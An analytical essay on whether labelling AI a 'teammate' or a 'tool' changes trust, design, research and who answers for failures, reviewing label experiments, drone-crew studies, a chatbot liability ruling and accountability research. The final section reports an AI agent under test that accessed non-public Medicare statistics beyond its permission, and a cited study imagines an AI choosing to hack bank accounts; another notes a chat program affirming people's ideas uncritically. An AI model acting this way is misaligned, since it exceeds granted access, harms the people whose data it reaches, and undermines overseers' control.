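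In the argument about working dogs, critics of the tool view explain that what they mean by "teammate" need not be human-like. But the word led these students to attribute more feeling, as well as more planning, to the software. This gives some support to Shneiderman's worry about the picture that comes with "teammate", at least for people who use AI. Even so, the AI teammate in the second study scored well below the middle of the scale for conscious experience, so the typical student did not believe that it had feelings.

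More elaborate portrayals have produced similar effects. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (2025), portraying language models as companions led people to attribute more mental capacities to them. However, "companion" is a warmer word than "teammate", and a portrayal can suggest far more than a name. The effects may also depend on which mental capacity people attribute to the system. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), Pauketat, Shank and colleagues found that on average sentience changed people's reactions to AI more than autonomy did.

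Harris-Watson and colleagues say that their experiments may show the largest effect a label can have, because the students had only a brief description to go on. Someone who works with the drone planner every day has much more to judge it by. The students were also unusually careful readers, because the researchers removed those who failed checks on their attention or on what they had read, keeping 485 of 876 in one experiment and 505 of 950 in the other. Many operators would presumably read a manual less carefully.

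### When one word pushes in two directions

The students also rated how useful the AI would be, how easy it would be to interact with and whether they intended to interact with it. In the third study, the word "teammate" seemed to raise these ratings in one way and lower them in another. The analysis splits the effect of the label into parts:

**total effect = direct effect + path through agency + path through conscious experience**

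A path is how much the label changes a perception, multiplied by how much the rating changes with each point of that perception. In the second study, for example, "teammate" raised perceived agency by 0.33 points, and the path through agency to usefulness was 0.12, so each extra point of agency went with about 0.36 points of usefulness (0.12 ÷ 0.33).

The direct effect is the part of the label's effect that the paths through agency and conscious experience don't explain. In the third study, the direct effect on usefulness was −0.27. If two students attributed the same agency and conscious experience to the AI, the one who read "teammate" would be expected to rate it 0.27 points *less* useful than the one who read "tool". The path through agency had the opposite sign, at +0.10.

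These two figures add up to a 0.17-point drop in usefulness for "teammate", but the label's overall effect also includes the path through conscious experience. Harris-Watson and colleagues report the full set of estimates in an appendix. The last column of the table gives the value that the conscious-experience path would need for the label to make no difference overall.

| Rating | Direct effect of "teammate" | Path through agency | Path through conscious experience needed for a total of zero |
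|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | −0.27 | +0.10 | +0.17 |
| Ease of interaction | −0.42 | +0.09 | +0.33 |
| Intention to interact | −0.35 | +0.13 | +0.22 |

If the path through conscious experience to usefulness were +0.17, the three parts would cancel out. A researcher who compared only average ratings would then conclude that the label had no effect, although it had changed what people thought in two opposite ways. If that path were zero, calling the AI a "teammate" would make it seem less useful overall.

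Harris-Watson and colleagues report that the label had no significant correlation with two of the three ratings before they took mind perception into account. Opposing effects that cancel out would explain that, but so would a small overall loss. The standard error of the direct effect on usefulness was 0.11, and with that much uncertainty a total effect of −0.17 would probably not be significant. Someone choosing a name for the drone planner mainly needs the total effect, because printing "teammate" on the manual brings both the direct effect and the effect through mind perception.

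The negative direct effects may also be partly an artefact. Students were randomly assigned a label to read, so a difference in average ratings between the two groups is good evidence about the label's effect. How much agency they saw in the AI was not randomly assigned, however. Students who are enthusiastic about AI may rate both its agency and its usefulness highly, which would make agency look more influential than it is. Because the direct effect and the effect through agency must add up to the same total, overestimating the positive effect through agency makes the direct effect look more negative than it is.

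The questionnaire's wording raises another doubt. The second study's questions included the assigned label, so some students judged whether they would find the "teammate" flexible to interact with. The third study used the same adapted questions. "Ease of interaction" has the largest negative direct effect of the three, and some of it may come from how strange the question sounds when the teammate is a piece of software.

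Citing 2023 results from Flathmann and colleagues, Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that a feeling of threat or job insecurity could explain the negative effects. They did not test this, and they note that the negative effects did not appear consistently across their studies. They recommend words like "support" or "assistant" as a compromise that might raise perceived agency without the risks of "teammate". That is plausible, but neither of their experiments compared "support" with "tool".

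The label "teammate" raised cognitive trust, the belief that a partner is competent and dependable, by 0.15 points through perceived agency. It raised affective trust, the sense that a partner cares, by 0.13 points through perceived conscious experience. The increase in affective trust is worrying if the drone planner doesn't care about its operator.

### The role people see for themselves

An employer can assign a machine a role without persuading staff to see it that way. Harris-Watson and colleagues distinguish the role people perceive from the role an organisation presents, and a German experiment shows how much the two can differ.

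Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, asked people to imagine a working day in recruiting or in science. Of the 217 participants left after exclusions, the analysis of AI roles used the 150 whose scenario involved an AI rather than a human assistant. Some of these read about an AI tool and others about an AI teammate. The two texts differed in the behaviour they described as well as in their wording, since the teammate communicated more and took the initiative, while the tool did something closer to mechanical work.

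The assigned role hardly affected whether people saw the system as a tool or a teammate. On a scale from 1 (a tool) to 100 (a teammate), people who read about a tool gave it an average rating of about 28, and those who read about a teammate gave it about 31. Both averages were closer to the tool end of the scale, and the difference between them was not significant.

Hoffmann and colleagues then compared people by the role they perceived. Those who saw the AI more as a teammate reported much more team cohesion, with a correlation of 0.80. However, Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the two scales may measure much the same thing. To measure the perceived role, they asked whether the person and the AI "form a social unit". To measure cohesion, they asked whether the person had a good relationship with the AI. They also describe the analysis as exploratory and the results as correlational,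 so the perceived role may not have produced the cohesion.

The survey by Harris-Watson and colleagues has the same limitation. Employees who see their AI as a teammate also find it more useful, but they may see it as a teammate *because* it has been useful. A manager who starts calling the company's software a teammate could therefore get none of the benefit.

Some evidence suggests that whether people see a system as a tool or a teammate depends on what it does and how much of it they see. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Güliz Tokadlı and Michael Dorneich, in which people found an AI system more teammate-like when it gave cues about its actions within the work environment than when it worked separately on a screen. In *Will human-autonomy teaming (HAT) mean that AI will be viewed more as a human-like teammate than an instrumental tool?*, people were more likely to rate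 an AI as a human-like teammate after seeing more of its simulated conversations with a user. Operators may well use a month of flights to decide whether the drone planner is a tool or a teammate, regardless of which manual came with it.

Not everyone wants a machine to have more of a mind. Harris-Watson and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which residents of a retirement home were more likely to use a robot if they saw less agency in it. People may like the idea of software that acts on its own at work but feel differently about a robot where they live.

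### From ratings to supervision

A label can change attitudes, though the changes are mostly modest and don't appear in every experiment. This is enough to reject the strongest wording-only view, that the name has no effects of its own. A more moderate version can still be held, because no experiment here showed that the name alone made people perform better or worse. Walliser and colleagues looked for such an effect and found none, though with their sample they could have missed one. Nass and colleagues measured reliance by how far students followed the computer, and the team name made no difference.

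There is even less evidence on oversight. The students read vignettes, so they had no machine's work to check. The 778 people who worked with a language model could check its work, but the main reported differences were in trust and tone, which don't show whether people caught its mistakes.

More trust does not always mean less checking, nor is it always an improvement, as Shaw's report explains. Trust is useful when it matches a system's reliability. Too much leads to complacency, and too little leads people to ignore a machine that would have helped. In a label experiment, the machine is equally reliable under both names. If operators trusted the drone planner about the right amount as a tool, any trust added by calling it a teammate would be too much. The new name helps only if they trusted it too little to begin with.

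Trust ratings can also change without a matching change in performance. In another of Shaw's experiments, 161 students supervised four simulated drones that identified vehicles as friendly or enemy. For some of the students, one drone was right only 70% of the time. Telling students how accurate each drone was and giving them feedback brought their trust closer to the drones' real reliability but did not improve their performance. In a further experiment, players intervened more in the automation's area when more was at stake, but they did not score significantly higher.

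The simulation with four drones would make a good test of the label. The students in it could accept a drone's identification of a vehicle without checking, or first look at a photograph of the vehicle for up to 2.5 seconds. A researcher could repeat the simulation, call the drones tools for half of the participants and teammates for the rest, and count how often people look at the photographs from the unreliable drone. The researcher would need roughly 500 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, about the size of the agency gap in the second Harris-Watson experiment. Fewer looks from the "teammate" group would be direct evidence for Shneiderman's fear about supervision, while more looks would support Endsley, who expects members of a team to back each other up.

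## Whether the framing changes what is built and studied

In the label experiments, people judged a system that somebody else had already designed. Shneiderman is more worried about the designers. He has said he wants to change "the way we imagine, talk about, and design AI systems", which assumes that how people talk about AI affects how they design it. Endsley similarly assumes that researchers who think of a machine as a teammate will study things that others miss. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a laboratory might learn a lot by treating machines as teammates while engineers go on building what they would have built anyway.

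### What the product histories can show

In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman says that many designers never consider any model for a machine except the way people talk to each other and form teams. He adds that repeated missteps have not put others off. He was already complaining about talking cash registers, cars and bank machines in a Forbes interview in the late 1990s. He said that users didn't want "a chatty bank", and that they might find it cute the first time but the second time it would only annoy them.

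The talking bank machine is weak evidence about the word "teammate", because a bank teller serves customers and isn't on a team with them. It is better evidence about imitating people, but only if the imitation caused the failure. Luther Simjian filed a patent in 1963 for a machine that let customers deposit cash without going to a bank. Nothing in UX Magazine's account suggests that it talked or had a persona, yet it didn't catch on either, and Simjian attributed this to who used it. Early bank machines could evidently fail for reasons unrelated to personality. Speech alone doesn't ruin a product either, since many GPS devices talk to the driver and Shneiderman includes GPS devices among his examples of good tools.

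His favourite example of success is the surgical robot. A surgeon sits at a console and controls the instruments with her hands, and the robot makes her movements smaller and steadier. This fits the picture of a tele-bot very well. But the designers had other reasons to leave the surgeon in charge, since no machine could have done the operation alone and few hospitals would have bought one built to operate alone. Designers who thought of the robot as a member of the surgical team would have faced the same limits. To credit the metaphor with the robot's success, we would need evidence that a rival company with similar money and technology thought of its robot as a colleague and built something worse.

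People can also apply either metaphor to a product after it has succeeded. Strategic Finance's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers*, an article about Shneiderman's ideas, calls financial traders' Bloomberg terminals "teammates", though ones that are not designed to seem human. Calling them tools instead would not have changed their design.

IMPACT, a US Air Force system described in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, is more informative because its designers used the team label while they were building it. One operator directs several unmanned vehicles by calling "plays", as a sports coach does, and software agents work out which vehicle should do what. The operator can change any part of a play at any time, and the system then reassigns the vehicles. The operator can also let the agents respond automatically to certain events agreed in advance. This is close to a supertool, although its designers thought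 of it as a human-autonomy team. One project isn't enough to show what designers usually do, but it does show that they can use the team frame without giving up human control.

### Two designs for one car

Xu and Gao compare two ways to design an automated car. They say frequent accidents led them to look for an alternative to current methods. The last column of the table is an inference from Shneiderman's published views.

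| Aspect | Current methods, according to Xu and Gao | Their teaming approach | Could a supertool designer choose it too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of the driving | Fixed between driver and car | Changes with conditions | Yes. Shneiderman would give the car all of the lane-keeping only in some circumstances |
| The driver's role | Mostly supervising | Driving together with the car | Yes. He wants high human control alongside high automation |
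| Communication | The car responds to inputs | Two-way, with shared responsibilities | Partly. He recommends alerts but wants people to keep responsibility |
| Leadership | Unclear | The human leads | Yes |
| Where ideas come from | Few theories of driving together | Research on human teams | Less likely |

Xu and Gao write that designers using current methods typically don't consider human-centred design at all. The second column therefore describes careless design as much as the tool metaphor, and a careful tool designer could reach most of the third column, so the comparison isn't really between the tool and teammate views. The framing matters mainly in the last row, because research on human teams prompts questions such as who notices an approaching ambulance first. Xu and Gao offer their approach as a framework to explore and don't report that anyone has built a car with it.

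The framing makes a clearer difference to what Samu and colleagues recommend. They conclude from their review that AI systems for decision support remain largely passive because designers rely too much on explanations. They say designers who want an active teammate need interactions that support shared mental models and let people and AI negotiate authority as they work. Someone who sees AI as a tool may not consider passivity a fault and would object to negotiating authority with software. Engineers who followed the recommendations would therefore build a different system from engineers who treated AI as a tool.

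### Where the sidekick's principles came from

Bruni and colleagues describe three prototypes to support their claim that the sidekick metaphor produced new design ideas:

- ALFRED searches hundreds of thousands of documents for Army intelligence analysts. It works in the background, without interrupting them, and adjusts to what they are likely to need next.
- CHEWBACCA displays repair instructions in augmented-reality glasses, so that junior aircraft mechanics in the Navy can work more like experts.
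- MAVERICK helps missile-defence analysts explore the petabytes of data that their simulators produce each week.

They drew three principles from the first project and compared them to the conduct of a good butler, who learns his employer's preferences, anticipates their needs and stays discreet. Later they reviewed more than a dozen projects and voted on the principles these had in common. This produced six, including removing routine work, fitting the user's workflow and preferring simplicity to cleverness. Most of the six could appear in any guide to good software, and one is that users can switch the automated help off. The butler comparison more plausibly explains why ALFRED works quietly in the background, since people don't usually expect a tool to start on its own.

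Bruni and colleagues write in their introduction that they first identified common principles, which then led them to the sidekick metaphor. That order is a problem for the claim, because it suggests the metaphor summed up what they had already learned. The metaphor may still have helped them apply those lessons to the next project, but they had no similar team working without it, and they leave the comparison with other frameworks to future work.

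A fair test would give designers briefs that differ only in what they call the system. Suppose 60 small teams each have a day to design the drone planner, and the brief calls it a "supertool" for 20 teams, a "teammate" for another 20 and "the system" for the rest. Engineers who don't know which brief a team received then count the routes on screen, the unprompted warnings and the ways for the operator to step in, and note whether the planner has a human name or voice. Shneiderman would predict more human names and voices in the teammate designs. Endsley would predict more warnings and better handovers. If both were right, the teammate metaphor would improve designs in some ways and worsen them in others. The product histories and the sidekick projects can't separate the effects of the metaphor from those of the brief, because both varied together.

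### A machine in the pilot's seat

A better worked example of the claim about research comes from the laboratory where Nancy Cooke and Nathan McNeese studied teams. Their colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote a program that could replace one member of a three-person drone crew. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared crews that included the program with all-human crews. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) gives fuller figures for an experiment with the same design and main findings.

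The crews flew a simulated drone and photographed ground targets. At each target, the navigator told the pilot what was coming up, the pilot and photographer agreed on a height and speed, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good. The crew members communicated only by text chat. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes, each with 11 or 12 targets. Ten crews had the program as their pilot and ten had a novice human pilot. In the other ten, the pilot was an experimenter who followed a script for asking for information and passing it on at the right moment.

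| Average | Program as pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency score for handling targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Updates about members' own status | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests for the same thing | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Crews with the program did about as well overall as crews with a novice, since the gap between 293 and 249 was not statistically significant. But they handled each target less efficiently, which Cooke and colleagues attribute to how crew members shared information. Crew members "push" information when they offer it unasked and "pull" it when they request it. All-human crews asked fewer questions about other members' status over the five missions, as one would expect if people were learning what the others needed. Crews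 with the program showed no such decline. Cooke and colleagues conclude that these crews pulled more than they pushed and that their coordination had not matured.

The raw counts make this conclusion less secure. Crews with the program asked about each other's status 5.5 times in the first mission and 5.8 times in the last. Crews with a novice pilot began at 14.2 and fell to 7.4, so they still asked more often in the last mission. The program also had trouble with ordinary language, and the researchers gave people a template for writing to it, which may have discouraged them from asking or offering anything extra. In four missions the program stopped responding, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores.

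The expert's crews show most clearly how much a well-timed message might help, though the expert also flew better than the novices, which would have helped on its own. Other researchers have taken up the idea. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a 2026 review, partly attributes the lower awareness scores of crews with software members to the software's failure to anticipate, especially when something unexpected happens. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues (2021) had a person play the part of the AI and studied how offering information in advance was related to trust.

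### Would tool researchers have measured it?

The team frame clearly led Cooke and colleagues to count these messages. They had predicted that the program would do better independently than as a team player, and that it would send and request information at the wrong times. Their laboratory had been studying teams since 1997, and its experiments had suggested that interaction matters more to a team than shared knowledge. They took their list of messages to count from earlier crews in the same simulator. Research on human teams thus led to a question about machines, as Endsley's side describes.

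They also had a good reason to look beyond the program's own performance. When the developers tested it with simple software partners, it averaged 889 points over 120 runs, well above the novice human pilots. With people in the other two seats, it averaged 608. Some of the drop may come from the missions in which it stopped responding, but a company that had tested it only with the software partners would have thought it was ready.

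Tool researchers test more than the program, however. Shneiderman would want to watch people use it, and he would count repeated requests as a fault, since he asks for continuous displays and completion reports. But he would probably fix the fault differently. In one sample message in Cooke and colleagues' report, a photographer about to take a picture asks the pilot whether they are at 2,000 feet. A tool designer could put the altitude on the photographer's screen, so nobody would have to ask for it or remember to report it.

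That solution is harder to see if the machine has taken a person's seat and communicates as a person would. The program had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and people still needed a template to talk to it. This looks like the costly imitation that Shneiderman warns about. But the project had a sound reason to imitate a person, because one of its aims was to fill empty seats in training exercises, where the machine has to behave like the missing person. The altitude display would be cheaper for an ordinary survey flight.

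Researchers whose questions come from thinking in terms of teams may also get answers that suit those who see AI as a tool. In an earlier experiment with 20 all-human crews, Cooke and colleagues told the navigators and photographers in half the crews that the pilot was synthetic. These people sent 696 suggestions, compared with 511 in the other crews, and Cooke and colleagues infer that they felt a greater need to control a machine. The difference was not statistically significant, and most of those told the pilot was synthetic later said they had suspected it was human. But if the effect is real, people who think their partner is a machine tend to direct it more, as a tool advocate would want.

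The team frame influenced *Teammates Instead of Tools* less than the title suggests. The study varies the agents' level of autonomy, and no participants work with agents presented as tools. The frame did affect what the study measured, adding team coordination and team effectiveness to familiar measures such as workload and stress.

### A chat program in place of a colleague

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment and uses "teammate" in another way. The participants were 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, 776 of whom provided complete data. In one-day online workshops between May and July 2024, they worked on real product problems from their own business units. Some worked alone and others in pairs, with one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Some individuals and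 some pairs had AI, and the rest did not.

The AI was a chat program built on OpenAI's GPT-4, or GPT-4o in the July workshop. Participants got an hour of training in prompting it and a document of recommended prompts, which only 38% of them used. Pairs worked over Microsoft Teams, with one person sharing a screen. Experts who didn't know how each proposal had been produced then rated its quality from 1 to 10.

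Compared with people who worked alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher (roughly 6%), individuals with AI 0.37 higher (roughly 10%) and pairs with AI 0.39 higher (roughly 10%). One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, which is the main reason for the paper's title. The pairs were a modest standard, since most partners barely knew each other and worked together for one day.

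Without the AI program, individuals from research and development tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff suggested commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared among those who used it. Pairs with AI had about a 15% chance of producing a proposal in the top tenth, compared with about 6% for individuals without it.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues try to estimate how much of the program's benefit came from doing a colleague's job. The program raised the scores of individuals by 0.37 standard deviations but those of pairs by only about 0.15. They treat the 0.15 as help unrelated to collaboration, which is about 40% of the benefit to individuals (0.15 ÷ 0.37), and suggest that the other 60% came from replacing some of what a human partner provides. They call the estimate indicative, and it is very uncertain because the gain for pairs could be a chance result (p = 0.24).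 Pairs could also gain less even if the program were not acting as a teammate, because two kinds of help that overlap add less together than the sum of what each adds alone. A good database of market research, for example, would help a lone engineer more than an engineer who already had a marketing specialist on the call.

### The same experiment described as a study of a tool

The paper's findings on quality would read the same whether the text generator were called a tool or a teammate. It helped one professional write proposals about as good as those of a pair without it, and it made the suggestions of technical and commercial staff more alike. The researchers varied who had the program but never compared different names for it, so they did not test whether the label has an effect.

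The framing may have had more effect on the study's design. Someone studying a tool would naturally compare people who have it with people who don't. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also included pairs of people because they wanted to know whether AI could provide some of the benefits of human teamwork. But a manager who wonders whether software could save the company a salary would want the same comparison without needing to call the software a teammate.

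They also measured emotions, because people often enjoy working with others. Individuals with AI reported a larger rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement than those without it, by 0.46 standard deviations. This gives some reason to doubt Shneiderman, who told Forbes that users don't want "an electronic buddy", but less if the participants were simply pleased to have a program that made a hard day's work easier, as a photographer might be with a good camera. The effect might also fade over time. According to *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, people often find work with AI less meaningful and motivating than work with another person, and tend to see AI as a subordinate.

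The "teammate" framing is most useful for understanding a result in which the AI did not behave like a teammate. Each person or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their own best idea about half the time, compared with only about 37% for people with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the program may have affirmed people's ideas where a colleague would have disagreed. Someone who thinks of the program as a writing tool could also record this drop, but thinking of it as a colleague makes them more likely to notice that nobody argued and to try a version of the program that argues.

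Cooke and colleagues would probably have studied the workshops quite differently from Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who study management and concentrated on the quality of the proposals and how people felt. People had to ask the chat program for everything they got from it, and researchers studying the drone crews treated too much asking as a weakness. Both groups called the machine a teammate and then asked the questions usual in their own fields. This counts against Tong's claim that the choice between "tool" and "teammate" dictates what researchers study. Dell'Acqua and colleagues recorded every prompt and response and transcribed the pairs' conversations, so someone from Cooke's field could still count who asked for information and who offered it.

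## Whether the framing changes who answers for failures

Suppose the survey drone comes down on a road and damages a parked car. People who ask who is responsible may mean different things. A passer-by may want to know who is to *blame*, meaning who deserves criticism for the crash. The car owner's insurer wants to know who is *liable*, meaning who has to pay under the law. The survey company's manager wants to know who was supposed to *supervise* the planner at the time. Staff could blame the planner even if a court makes the company pay and the operator was on the rota as supervisor. Calling the planner a teammate might therefore change one of these answers without changing the others.

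Shneiderman's worry that talk of partnership makes responsibility less clear could apply to all three. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), raises the same concern. If people talk about a self-driving car's poor judgement after an accident, they may overlook the developers, the company and the operators. But the review says researchers still need controlled, long-term studies to measure how much effect such language has by itself.

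### A portrait with several makers

In October 2018, Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a machine-learning program, for $432,500, against an original estimate of $10,000. Christie's announced that an artificial intelligence had created the portrait. All the money went to Obvious, the Paris collective that had selected, printed and marketed the picture, and none to Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old whose code Obvious had apparently reused with few changes.

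*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested whether describing an AI as a tool or as an artist affects who gets the credit. People recruited online read a story about an AI-generated picture. One version described the AI as a tool used by a human artist, and the other as an artist acting for itself. The picture either sold at a prestigious auction house or broke copyright law and brought a fine. Participants rated how responsible the AI and each human character were, then divided $400,000 in earnings or fines among the human characters.

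When the story described the AI as an agent, readers held the artist less responsible, and held both the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible. The money followed the same pattern. Some of the responsibility therefore moved from the person who used the program to the person who made it.

That complicates Shneiderman's argument, which is mainly about users being able to take responsibility for their devices. If the drone crashed because of a fault in the planner's code, people who thought of the planner as an agent might be quicker to consider the developer's responsibility. Epstein and colleagues mention the opposite danger, which Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where the person nearest to a failure is blamed for it, as when passengers shout at an airline clerk over a cancelled flight. Calling the planner a "tool" could lead people to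 blame the drone operator in the same way.

The story also included a crowd of people whose work had supplied the program's inputs. Describing the AI as an agent made no significant difference to how much money they were allotted, so the experiment gives little support to Sarkar's worry about hidden labour. In the agent version, however, the AI artist also acted independently, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this behaviour from that of the human-like language.

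### A dangerous cure for a cold

In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a program that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. The two versions of the story described the same events and differed mainly in grammar. In one, the program "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the program generated the recommendation, but the sentence was passive and didn't mention an error.

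On a scale up to 100, students gave the program an average of 50 for responsibility in the first version and 49 in the second. They gave the company 72 and 69. Petersen and Almor found that wording had an effect only when their statistical models accounted for students' experience with AI. Students with little experience held the program more responsible when the text presented it as an agent, while those with more experience did not. Petersen and Almor had predicted this, reasoning that people who know how AI works should depend less on how a text describes it.

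They also report that the agent wording reduced the responsibility students assigned to the company, but this result depends on the statistical model, since the company's plain average was slightly higher with that wording. Both versions ended with the families preparing to sue the company, which may have led students to hold it responsible regardless of the wording.

### An employee called ALEX-3

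Neither experiment used the word "teammate" or involved people doing their own jobs. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) came much closer in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft from March. (HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that a version of the paper came out in July.) They gave 813 managers in human resources and finance 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from an employee who reported to them, either an AI named ALEX-3 or a human named Alex. The managers then divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, the AI system and their company's leaders.

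Across all the managers, Wiles and colleagues found no significant difference between the tool and the AI employee on any main outcome. They did find differences among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts. The table shows each change relative to the tool version.

| Who gets the points | AI tool | Change for AI employee | Change for human employee |
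|---|---|---|---|
| **All managers** | | | |
| The manager | 59 | −1.7 | −3.4 |
| The AI system | 14 | +3.2 | −13.6 |
| The team | 21 | −2.5 | +12.3 |
| **Companies with AI agents on a chart** | | | |
| The manager | 51 | −9.3 | +6.2 |
| The AI system | 19 | +8.4 | −20.0 |
| The team | 21 | +2.8 | +6.6 |

BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of an article by several of the researchers, gives the 9-point and 8-point shifts as findings from more than 1,200 managers. In the draft, the shifts come only from managers at companies with AI agents on a chart. These managers made up 23% of the 1,261 in the initial survey, and at that rate the experiment had only about 60 of them for each version. For both shifts, the contrast with other companies is also statistically weak, significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

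The versions also differed in more than the name. In the tool version, the managers had produced the drafts themselves with a program they had recently started using, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. People have good reason to take more responsibility for their own drafts and to check a new program more carefully. But the differences were the same at every company, so they don't explain why only managers at some companies reacted. Wiles and colleagues suggest that "AI employee" sounds like empty talk until a company has given AI agents formal roles.

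The experiment also measured supervision, which the experiments on trust did not. In companies with AI agents on the org chart, managers who reviewed ALEX-3's drafts scored about 16% lower at finding errors than those who reviewed the tool's drafts, even though they had read that ALEX-3 reported to them.

They also asked for another reviewer more often, by 22 percentage points from a base of 50%. This was partly sensible, because the experiment rewarded managers who asked after missing most of the errors and penalised those who asked when they had not. In these companies, the requests matched the managers' performance better under the employee label. A company might therefore still catch the errors, but somebody else would have to check for them.

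### When the machine chooses the means

Having an AI partner can increase the blame a person receives, rather than reduce it. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies in which 1,801 people read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake with loans, such as rejecting applicants unfairly. The story didn't establish which member was at fault. Participants held the human member more responsible when the partner was an AI than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points out of 100, even when they had to imagine being the human member.

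Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by perceived autonomy. In their account, people see an AI as working within limits that others have set, so they attribute the decision to the human. If that is right, a label will shift blame to a machine only if it makes the machine seem freer to choose. The studies varied the partner but not its label, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister them. Their result still counts against the idea that people will readily blame any machine on a team.

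Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much an AI decided in a story where it takes money by hacking bank accounts. When the user had told the AI to do this, people rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack the accounts, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference.

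These shifts are much larger than those in the label experiments, although part of the drop for the user must come from his no longer ordering a crime. The shifts suggest that if the invoice agent changed the tax code without permission, people would blame it whether it was called a tool or a teammate. Carro and Lagnado also found that adding a developer to the story made people see the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause of the harm.

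### The airline and its chatbot

Courts and tribunals don't have to follow these intuitions. The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. According to the site's chatbot, customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of getting their ticket, but according to a page it linked to, the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid full fare and applied within the 90 days, but didn't get the reduced fare.

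Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that a remarkable submission and rejected it. He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

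Rivers treated the chatbot much as someone who calls AI a tool would. But Air Canada would probably have gained little if he had treated the chatbot as an employee, because employers generally answer for what their employees tell customers at work. To escape liability, the airline needed the chatbot to be independent of the company, and neither "tool" nor "teammate" implies that.

The ruling has limits as a guide to agents. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision. Barry Sookman, in a commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), considers it a small extension of older law on automated tools that follow a fixed program. The chatbot only gave information, whereas an agent can spend money or alter records. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether suitable terms would have protected it.

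### What the seller calls it and what the contract assigns

Contract terms matter because companies are now selling agents as colleagues. Hoffa reports that Asana and Microsoft have presented their AI agents as teammates. Wiles and colleagues quote Amazon describing agents as "intelligent teammates". In their survey, 31% of managers said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate. An executive at a logistics company told them that its agent was "technically an equivalent peer on your team". That claim goes beyond the teammate view, in which the machine is not a person's equal.

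This marketing doesn't determine who pays for a failure. Suppose a company buys a "planning teammate" and a drone hits a car on a route it planned. The company's contract with the seller may settle whether the seller must cover any of the loss, up to what limit, and whether someone at the company should have checked each route. A buyer should look for those clauses in the terms of service before relying on the word "teammate". A seller could call its product a teammate and still leave the whole loss with the customer, and a seller of "tools" could agree to share it.

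Moffatt's case was between a customer and the airline. It didn't address how a company and its software supplier should divide a loss, which is the question the drone company would most need answered.

### Who answered in Sydney

On 6 October 2026, an Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI about an agent that had gained access to non-public statistics in a portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent gained access in June, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, declined to appear. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, flew from the United States to answer for the company and began with an apology.

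News reports called the agent "rogue", which makes it sound like an employee who had disobeyed orders. The committee still questioned the company, and many of its questions were about what people had done. OpenAI learned of the access in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon explained that staff had treated the incident as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, and he said this was not good enough.

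Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the access might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. A parliament can ask a company to explain a failure only if someone has noticed and reported it. OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during such tests, and the government is considering a law that would make companies report such incidents.

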